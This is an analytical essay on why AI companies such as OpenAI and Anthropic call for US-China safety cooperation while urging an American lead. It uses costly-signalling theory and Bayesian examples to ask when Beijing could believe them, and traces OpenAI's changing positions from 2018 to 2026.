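# AI companies that call for international safety cooperation while urging the United States to win the AI race

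## Two messages from the same companies

A handful of American companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The leading ones have told governments that the United States and China should cooperate to keep AI safe. They have also told governments, sometimes through the same executives, that the United States must stay ahead of China.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has sent both messages. On 13 March 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan. He wanted American-led AI to prevail over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), warned that the American lead was narrowing, and proposed sorting countries into three tiers. China and a few countries aligned with it would be in the bottom tier, with no access to what he called democratic AI systems. On 13 May 2026, hours before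 President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global body to govern AI, led by the United States and with China as a member. He used the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and has China as a member, as his model, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

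OpenAI does not seem to have changed its mind in the fourteen months between the two statements. Thirteen days after the briefing, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress and linked computing power to national security and to spreading AI built on democratic values. In July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked for both a US-led international framework for AI standards and a US-led "democratic AI stack" (roughly, the chips, data centres and models on which other countries would build). The May proposal also combined the two messages, since Lehane presented America's technological lead as the country's opportunity to set up a global body.

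In this section, a cooperation message is a statement in favour of safety talks, shared limits or global institutions that include rival states. A lead message is a statement that the United States, or democracies in general, must stay ahead of China in AI. A company can hold both positions without contradicting itself. Rival states have also cooperated while racing each other. In the early 1960s, at the height of the nuclear arms race, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

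Some decisions force a company to choose between the two aims. For example, developing AI more slowly might make it safer but also let Chinese developers catch up. A company would then slow down only if it cared more about shared safety than about the American lead. Before facing that choice, companies with different priorities might have made the same public statements.

### The companies

In July 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called for an international forum on AI standards. He argued that no single country should dominate the technology, but the forum would be led by the United States, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported.

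Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he helped found it to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* combines both messages by asking Washington to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Google trains its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, a laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud business and also trains its own. The other two companies are Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and makes Grok.

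These firms compete with one another and want different policies. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter limits on chip sales, which Semafor described as a departure from the stance of Microsoft and of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. They agree more on global standards. At the G7 summit in June 2026, several AI chief executives, including Altman and Hassabis, discussed with heads of state how to create a standards forum that the United States might lead, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

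### Chips and distillation

Lead messages usually come with requests attached, and two of them recur: tighter export controls and action against distillation.

The export controls at issue are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They matter because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, often running for months, and American companies design the best ones. A developer that cannot buy enough of them has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the US government designed the controls explicitly to safeguard an American advantage in AI.

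It is harder to say how well the controls work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American models in mathematics. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first American limits. Anthropic (2025) told Congress, in written answers, that DeepSeek had probably secured these chips before Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Supporters of controls will conclude that the early rules were too loose, while sceptics will conclude that Chinese engineers manage with the chips they can get. Anthropic takes the first view, but it has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with the developers whose access to chips it wants Washington to restrict.

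Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities for a fraction of what they originally cost to develop. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

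OpenAI made that accusation against DeepSeek in a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences. Google, Anthropic and xAI have accused Chinese companies of the same practice, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. The White House has also taken up the complaint, with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, writing in a memo that large-scale distillation lets foreign companies offer products that look comparable on selected tests at much lower cost. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he added that it also lets them strip out security protections.

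The case against distillation includes both commercial and safety arguments. A company could believe both, but one that cared only about its revenue would also have good reason to mention safety. A reader in Beijing who sees only the memo has little evidence to tell which kind of company wrote it.

### What the two governments had done

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Joe Biden and Xi first discussed AI as presidents when they met in 2023. Their governments held their first talks dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Kratsios has since told Congress that the administration continues to "push back against global AI governance",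 according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

This makes the message about keeping the American lead the easier one to deliver in Washington. Lehane's letter of March 2025 opened with a line from one of Trump's executive orders about sustaining American global dominance, and it went to officials who were writing a plan to achieve that. His remark of May 2026 was a little riskier, because White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. That is some reason to take the remark seriously, but not a strong one. The president was in Beijing that day, and American officials had already said they would explore a regular channel with China on AI, so speaking favourably of Chinese membership suited the occasion just as the talk of dominance had suited the earlier one.

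### Why a rival state would listen to a company

A state that wants a rival to hold back from something dangerous has to offer reassurance that it won't exploit the rival's restraint. If Washington proposed several months of safety testing in both countries before any developer released a powerful new model, Beijing would want to know whether American companies would really wait, and whether they would use a Chinese delay to pull further ahead. Americans have the same worry about China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants AI development to slow down but argues that US companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. Each side can have these worries even if it believes the other is sincere about the dangers, because a company can fear what it is building and still welcome a larger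 lead when the delay ends.

States have ways to do this without a treaty. A confidence-building measure helps rival states judge each other's intentions without a binding agreement. The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which let each government ask the other what it was doing, though it limited no weapons. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is another. Rivals can also make such measures binding. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and the country below may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors.

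Cold War measures of this kind dealt with weapons that governments controlled, but the most capable AI models belong to companies. According to a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, private firms lead much of the innovation, and their motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. A foreign government that studied only official American statements would overlook the people who decide what to train next and when to release it. It would also miss some of the drafting of American policy. Lehane's letter of March 2025 allowed the government to reuse its contents in the AI Action Plan without attribution.

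AI companies' messages can matter to Beijing even though companies do not set US policy. OpenAI cannot admit China to an international body or promise that Washington will leave chip sales alone, and the White House can ignore Lehane's proposal. If companies could only talk, a prudent Chinese official might reasonably treat the proposal as public relations and wait for the State Department. But a company also controls things that bear directly on China's fears, such as how fast it develops its models, whom it lets inspect them and what it asks Congress for. Some of those choices may require sacrifices that an insincere company would not make, and scholars call such choices costly signals. CSET's brief also suggests that compatible messages from governments and companies make a commitment more credible, which gives Beijing a reason to compare the two.

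On Wednesday, May 13, 2026, Lehane offered China a seat in a global body. The next day Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. The paper supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, and holds that the prospects for it are best when the American advantage is large. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the same day that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

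An official in Beijing could read all this generously: the Americans want talks and are candid about their bargaining position. Lehane, Anthropic and Bessent would say more or less the same of themselves. The official could also conclude that the leader offers safety talks to keep its followers behind. Nothing anyone said on those two days rules out either reading, and more statements of the same kind would hardly help. In September, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, was still "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*). Five days earlier, ABC News had published *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), whose headline added that each country saw the other as the problem.

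Two questions remain. The first is whether outsiders can tell which message a company would act on if it could not act on both. The second is which message a rival government, above all the Chinese government, takes as the company's real position. The answers may differ. A company might mean everything it says about cooperation and still persuade nobody in Beijing, because it spent the same month asking Congress to cut off China's supply of chips. The Chinese government might also come to trust a company that would abandon cooperation the first time it meant giving up a product launch.

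## When a rival government has reason to believe a company

A Chinese official who hears that OpenAI would welcome China into a global AI body cannot directly check whether the company means it. She can ask how much more likely a sincere company is to say this than an insincere one. If both are about equally likely to say it, she has learned almost nothing about OpenAI's sincerity.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, makes this precise. Call a company willing if it would accept binding limits on its AI development, and unwilling if it would not. In its odds form the rule is:

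odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a willing company produces the evidence ÷ chance that an unwilling one does)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the official starts out giving a company a 20% chance of being willing, and that 90% of willing companies and 80% of unwilling ones would call for global cooperation. Out of 100 such companies, 18 of the 20 willing ones and 64 of the 80 unwilling ones would make the call, so 18 of the 82 companies making it would be willing. When the company calls for cooperation, her estimate therefore rises from 20% to about 22%.

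Suppose the company now does something harder, such as opening its data centres to foreign inspectors. If 60% of willing companies would do this and 15% of unwilling ones would, the ratio is 4, the odds rise to about 1.13, and the official's estimate of the probability that the company is willing rises to about 53%. If the company had opened its data centres without ever calling for cooperation, that estimate would be 50%.

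Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it requires no sacrifice, so that sincere and insincere speakers can make it equally easily. The call for cooperation is close to cheap talk, and repeating it hardly helps, because an unwilling company that has given one speech can easily give nine more. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first statement, would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 45%, but ten speeches by one company are not independent.

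The official should also count inaction as evidence. If the company could have admitted inspectors and declined, she should lower her estimate from 22% to about 12%, because 85% of unwilling companies would decline, compared with 40% of willing ones. Her starting estimate also matters a great deal. A colleague who began at 5% would reach only 19% after both the statement and the inspections, without having made any mistake.

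*In the Eye of the Beholder*, an article on how leaders and intelligence services judge adversaries, argues that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to vivid, personal information. Intelligence organisations typically concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. A Chinese leader might therefore think he had learned more from one dinner with an American chief executive than from a year of inspections, while his analysts might concentrate on counting chips.

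### What the action has to cost

A costly signal completely separates willing companies from unwilling ones only if a willing company loses less by sending it than it gains by being believed, and an unwilling company loses more than it would gain.

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion if the rival government believed it was willing to slow down, whether or not it was, perhaps because Chinese developers would then slow down too. The company deposits $3 billion with a neutral party and forfeits it if it trains a model above an agreed size. A willing company that is content to stay below that size loses only the use of the money for a while, which might cost it $200 million. An unwilling company must either break the rule and lose $3 billion or give up larger models from which it expected to earn more than $1 billion, so only the willing company has a reason to sign.

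In practice the separation is rarely complete, because companies differ in what they would lose by an action and what they hope to gain from it. This is why 15% of the unwilling companies in the earlier example admitted inspectors anyway. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) points out that a credible signal has to hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one, so a large sacrifice that hurts both equally may reveal very little.

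### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, tied hands and sunk costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs and reducible costs by considering whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. CSET has suggested AI examples of all four.

The sender of a signal ties its hands by exposing itself to a penalty that applies only if it later breaks its word. For example, an AI company might publicly promise to test and evaluate its models. If it broke that promise, customers, staff and regulators could hold the breach against it. The strength of the signal depends on how willing they are to do so.

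A sender can't recover sunk costs, whatever it does next. A company that builds a large testing facility shows that it will spend money on testing, but it can still release a dangerous model the next year at no extra expense.

Instalment costs fall due in the future, whatever the sender does. Tools that track how a data centre uses its AI chips are an example, because somebody has to run and maintain them every year. An observer will discount such a signal if the company might quietly stop paying.

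Reducible costs are those the sender pays up front but can partly recover by behaving as it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight recovers part of the expense if war comes, because the shelters reduce the damage. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings researchers can examine more easily. This investment will be useful to a company that later submits to inspection, but it might also help the company improve its products, so a company unwilling to be inspected could make the same investment. The $3 billion deposit is a clearer example of a reducible cost.

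Quek tested the four kinds in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read about an imaginary Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
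|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more credible when the cost was 2. For the other three types, a cost of 2 did no better than no cost, and with instalment costs even the difference between 0 and 10 could have been chance. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve, because a determined sender would have sent a bigger one. These results are discouraging for an AI company that hopes to impress Beijing with a modest gesture. However, the participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat of war, and Chinese officials might react differently to a company's promise of restraint.

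*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds to a question closer to Beijing's: how could the United States convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival? In the paper's model, sunk costs do little to convince them. A restrained government and an aggressive one both want to stop a rival from attacking before the AI is ready. An aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, because it also expects to gain from dominating the rival afterwards. The same could be true of companies, if an unwilling company has more to gain from a Chinese slowdown than a willing one does.

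Their result for tied hands is more encouraging. If the penalty for breaking a promise exceeds everything an aggressive government could gain by breaking it, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it. The rival never learns which kind it faced, but it is safe. A company's deposit could work the same way. If it is large enough, Beijing does not need to know whether the company is sincere. But the gains from a decisive lead in AI might exceed any sum that a government or a company would agree to put at risk. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its word, one of the more promising kinds, but they see the same problem of scale.

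### Companies as senders

Most of this theory is about states. CSET's brief, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), also treats companies as senders of signals, and warns that they may think about costs differently from governments and from firms in other industries and countries. A ministry might see a six-month delay as trivial while the company sees it as losing a market. The brief also notes that some signals are unintentional, and that a sender of several signals can contradict itself.

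In 2023, OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model, describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks thought well of the card, but it made less of an impression as evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, built on a model that its customers already used widely. Its success led competitors to hurry, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up internal reviews of its products. Most people noticed the ChatGPT release more than the system card, though OpenAI had not intended the release as a signal.

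Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. "Decoding Intentions" classes the lost revenue as an instalment cost and argues that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor. Amodei has since given a similar account in an interview reported by NDTV, saying that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely.

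This is better evidence than a speech, though it is hard to say how much better. A young company might also delay a product because it is short of chips or unsure that the product works, and later describe the delay as restraint. An official in Beijing would want to know how often that happens. She would also notice that Anthropic wanted to avoid a race with other companies in 2022, which does not show what it would do in a race with China.

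The same calculation can include contradictory signals. Suppose 70% of willing companies and 90% of unwilling ones would tell Washington that America must stay ahead of China. If the official hears this after the call for cooperation, her estimate falls from 22% to 18%, slightly below where it started. But if willing companies say it as often as unwilling ones, because their listeners in Washington expect it, her estimate should stay at 22%. So she needs to know why companies say it, and they have little reason to tell her.

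### Why it is harder to reassure than to threaten

A state that moves troops to a border to show that it will fight also prepares for the fight. A state that is bluffing pays for the move too, but benefits much less from it. According to Yoder, reassurance seldom gives honest states this advantage. A state that cuts its forces to show peaceful intentions becomes more vulnerable to its rival and to third countries, even if it is sincere. An AI company that delays a model to reassure China is in much the same position, because it can lose customers to other American companies whether or not it is sincere.

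So honest companies hold back, and the weak signals they do send are easy to imitate. An observer should therefore read less into inaction. Suppose inspections are so burdensome that only 20% of willing companies and 5% of unwilling ones would admit inspectors. Admitting them is as good a sign as before, since the ratio is still 4, but a refusal now lowers the official's estimate that the company is willing from 22% to 19%, rather than to 12% as in the earlier case. Beijing would be wrong to treat every sacrifice a company declines to make as proof of bad faith.

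Tying their hands would spare honest senders most of the burden of signalling, but somebody has to be ready to punish a broken promise. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or did not punish them at all. Patell and Guest, however, cite a survey experiment in which the prospect of such punishment could make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it. An American company that abandoned a promise of restraint towards China might face even less punishment at home.

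Changes in power make intentions even harder to judge. A state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when its cooperation with American-led institutions was what one would expect from either a friendly China or a hostile one waiting to grow stronger. If AI makes the United States much more powerful, Beijing will have the same difficulty judging American intentions. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change when the people in charge do. A company's current chief executive cannot say much about what a successor would do with a far more capable model.

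It can also be unclear which issue a cooperative act concerns. Yoder describes American uncertainty over whether China's claims in the South China Sea concern natural resources and national identity, or trade routes and the military balance. Washington cares far more about trade routes and the military balance, so if China had ambitions there, it would have reason to talk about national identity instead. Similarly, an American AI company could sincerely want both to work with Chinese laboratories on preventing engineered pandemics and to see the United States dominate the technology. Beijing could not infer from the company's cooperation on pandemics whether it also wanted American dominance.

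A sincere company may therefore look unconvincing through no fault of its own. Reassurance is still possible, and Yoder does not claim otherwise.

### From the company to the government

Suppose the official is nevertheless persuaded and raises her estimate of the chance that the company is willing from 20% to 53%. She still has to estimate whether the American government will accept limits. If she puts that chance at 30% when the company is willing and 25% when it is not, her overall estimate rises only from 26% to just under 28%. The company's sincerity matters to her only to the extent that it constrains its government, which in this example is very little.

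She need not discount the company's technology in the same way. Patell and Guest expect that the US government could buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent, and that the two might become more closely linked. They add that rivals may believe in close links even where few exist. They quote research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Those researchers consistently connected the company's capabilities with American state power. An official who thinks this way will count a company's models as American strength and largely ignore its wishes. This may be fair, because a government that has bought a model can use it without sharing the seller's views on arms races.

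A company could try to close this gap by limiting what anyone, including its own government, can do with its models. Patell and Guest discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. A model that reliably followed such a document would refuse to help threaten another state's survival. But training a model to follow one sometimes fails, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove its refusals. Beijing would have to be confident that Washington had no altered copy and that no equally capable model was running in a secret US data centre. OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to show Chinese inspectors its own models, but it cannot vouch for a copy in government hands or for a competitor's data centre.

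## OpenAI from global cooperation to democratic against authoritarian AI

OpenAI first made a promise about its competitors in its charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018. The company set out to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. It feared that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise, which mentioned neither China nor the United States, would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

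It would have been hard to hold OpenAI to this commitment, because the charter named no outside judge of whether a project shared OpenAI's values or was close enough to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Nothing in the wording ruled out a Chinese laboratory, although OpenAI may not have had one in mind. From the start, the company also wanted to lead, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In 2018, though, it did not connect its own lead with any country's.

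### An inspectorate for superintelligence

On 22 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. It proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either through a joint project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into effect.

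No country would have led this authority, which would have covered both American and Chinese projects. OpenAI wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to each country. That would have made it easier for a government that censors its chatbots to join. The proposal also required little of OpenAI in the short term, because it exempted models below a high capability threshold and described the risks of existing systems as similar to those of other internet technologies.

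On 10 June 2023, Altman spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by China's science ministry and the city government. He said the stakes for global cooperation had never been higher, according to Zheng in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. He praised China's AI talent and argued that alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue the aims people intend, needed the best minds from around the world. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2023) reported the appeal prominently.

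The speech risked little for OpenAI, which had hardly any Chinese business to gain or lose because ChatGPT was not available in China. Zheng also reports that in London at the end of May, Altman had said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a proposed law making AI companies accountable for how people used their systems. It is consistent to want strict rules for superintelligence and lighter ones for current products, but the rules for superintelligence were hypothetical, while European legislators were already working on rules for current products.

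### "No third option"

Thirteen months after the Beijing speech, on 25 July 2024, Altman published an article in the Washington Post titled "Who will control the future of AI?". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) recounts the two futures he described. In one, the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits around the world. In the other, authoritarian states would use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. In an interview with Axios previewing the article, he said that the democratic world needed to win (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

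Altman called for a US-led coalition and listed four things it would have to get right. He said American companies needed better security to stop hackers from stealing their models, and the country needed many more data centres and power plants. Washington also had to clarify its export controls and its rules on foreign investment in AI. Finally, the world needed new ways to agree on norms. He mentioned his earlier idea of an IAEA for AI as only one possible model, alongside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. He also wanted to keep up a dialogue with China.

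In July 2024, Altman still supported international cooperation but gave it a smaller role. In May 2023, the international authority had been his main answer to the danger of losing control of superintelligence. By July 2024, he stressed the danger that authoritarian governments would use AI for spying and cyberattacks, and he listed global institutions last among his remedies. He also used the word "democratic" differently. In 2023, he and his co-authors had wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits of AI, which would presumably have given Chinese citizens a say. By 2024, he was using the word for one group of countries and the AI they would build.

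A year later, OpenAI was using this contrast to sell a product. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help foreign governments build data centres and to provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and cultures. In return, the governments would invest in Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI had announced with Trump that January, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". The company hoped to start with ten projects. It presented democratic AI, which it said included free competition in a free market, as an alternative to authoritarian AI, and mentioned global standards only in passing.

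In a companion paper on security, OpenAI listed three principles for the programme, the first being to extend and maintain "our technology leadership". *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) warned European readers that China was making real progress with an "autocratic version of AI". These documents followed Lehane's March letter to the White House and repeated for foreign customers its contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI.

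### China's place in the proposals of 2026

Altman revived the IAEA idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying the world might need a similar body to coordinate AI internationally, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He wanted it to be able to respond quickly as circumstances changed.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI. They did not include the charter's promise to stop competing, which Euronews took to mean that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, since its website still carried the charter in June. Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more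 partners than the charter's clause, but it does not specify what would trigger such a period and includes no promise to stop competing. He also committed to being open about when and why the company's principles changed, but did not explain what had happened to the charter's promise.

Like the Washington Post article, the April document offered two futures. This time, a few companies would control superintelligence in one, while people would hold power in a decentralised way in the other. Altman did not mention China or authoritarian governments.

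After that, China's place in OpenAI's proposals varied with the occasion. When Lehane offered China a seat on the new body in May, he suggested building it by linking the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, with safety institutes abroad, Claims Journal reported. Three weeks later, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported American leadership on international standards and listed international governance bodies among more ambitious ideas that policymakers should begin to consider.

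At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman told the leaders that "the citizens of the free world make the rules", according to TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"*. Lehane told reporters afterwards that the talks had been about a forum for "the different democratic countries", Semafor reported. Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, Altman proposed sharing the technology with "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. That wording could include China. The statements are consistent if democracies set up the forum and China joins later, but China would then be accepting rules that others had written.

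In September, Altman came much closer to treating the two countries as equals. He told Fortune that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they agreed on AI, according to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026). He said each government worried that the other would reach superintelligence first, but neither should risk losing control of AI to win. He wanted rules on development, testing and monitoring that both countries would have to meet before going further. The two countries, or an international body, would check that neither broke the rules or pulled far ahead. He doubted that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors, would be enough.

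Altman thought such a deal should be easy and might fit on one page. His confidence looks misplaced. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024. American officials had hoped for at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit in late September, but AI became one item in trade negotiations. The rules might fit on one page, but oversight that both militaries would accept would require far more.

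On 21 September, ten days after the interview, OpenAI again called for the United States to lead, asking Washington to work through CAISI and with other countries on technical standards, including standards for recursive self-improvement (*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described the plan as a US-led coalition, the phrase Altman had used in 2024.

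### The essay of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people's abilities grew. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

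They suggested perplexity, which they called their closest approximation to a model's IQ, as the main measure of capability, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the words that actually came next in a test passage. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a model that predicted the words better would score lower. A limit on capability would thus be a minimum perplexity, and a developer would need to prove its safeguards before going below it.

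OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Two models with the same score might therefore differ widely in the problems they can solve, and a developer could stay above the perplexity floor while increasing its lead. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures despite their value to competitors, but they come from internal code, so neither Google nor a Chinese ministry can check them.

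Altman and Brockman did not state a role for governments. They wrote that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and they wrote of standards shared among developers without naming anyone to verify compliance or penalise a breach. The omission was odd for Altman, who had told the UN Security Council in September that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. The essay does not mention China either. Altman and Brockman wrote that developers must keep competing "commercially and nationally" while they agree on common standards.

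Leaving governments out might be sensible at first, because companies may be able to agree faster than Washington and Beijing. The 2023 proposal also had companies act before states. Altman and Brockman added that OpenAI was making costly safety decisions, including a pause in training that September, without knowing whether its competitors were doing the same. However, the 2023 proposal treated voluntary action by companies as a step towards an international inspectorate, while the 2026 essay proposes only voluntary action.

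### Why OpenAI's message may have changed

The explanation most favourable to Altman is that his view of China changed, but the dates don't fit it well. In July 2024 he supported his warning with China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world. Both date from 2017, before the charter, and he still appealed to Chinese researchers in 2023. DeepSeek's R1 appeared six months after his article, though it could explain why OpenAI wrote with more urgency in 2025. R1 explains OpenAI's position in 2026 less well, because the company accused DeepSeek of free-riding in February and then offered China a seat in May.

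A stronger China arguably makes cooperation more necessary, since American restraint alone would no longer keep superintelligence safe. But if China's progress is a reason both to race and to cooperate, it does not explain why OpenAI stressed one in 2024 and the other in 2026.

The change of government in Washington came too late to explain the 2024 article. Joe Biden was president, the election was more than three months away, and Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won. He may have been preparing for a Trump victory, but Biden had already restricted chip sales to China, so the article suited either outcome. Trump's return does help explain OpenAI's position in 2025. The company launched Stargate with him and promised to coordinate its foreign projects with his government, and Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* noted how well the programme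 matched the administration's aim of winning the race. The timing of the 2026 statements also suggests a link to meetings between Trump and Xi. Lehane made his offer on the day Trump landed in Beijing, and the Nobel remark came shortly before Xi's visit to America, though Altman's remark in New Delhi did not coincide with a meeting.

Commercial needs fit more of the record. In 2018, OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no product to sell, so stepping aside for a safer project would have cost it little revenue. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the promise to step aside, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of keeping the company's incentives sound. By 2026, OpenAI had become a for-profit company, and its investors would have had much to lose if it had stopped competing. It had also removed "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reported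 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

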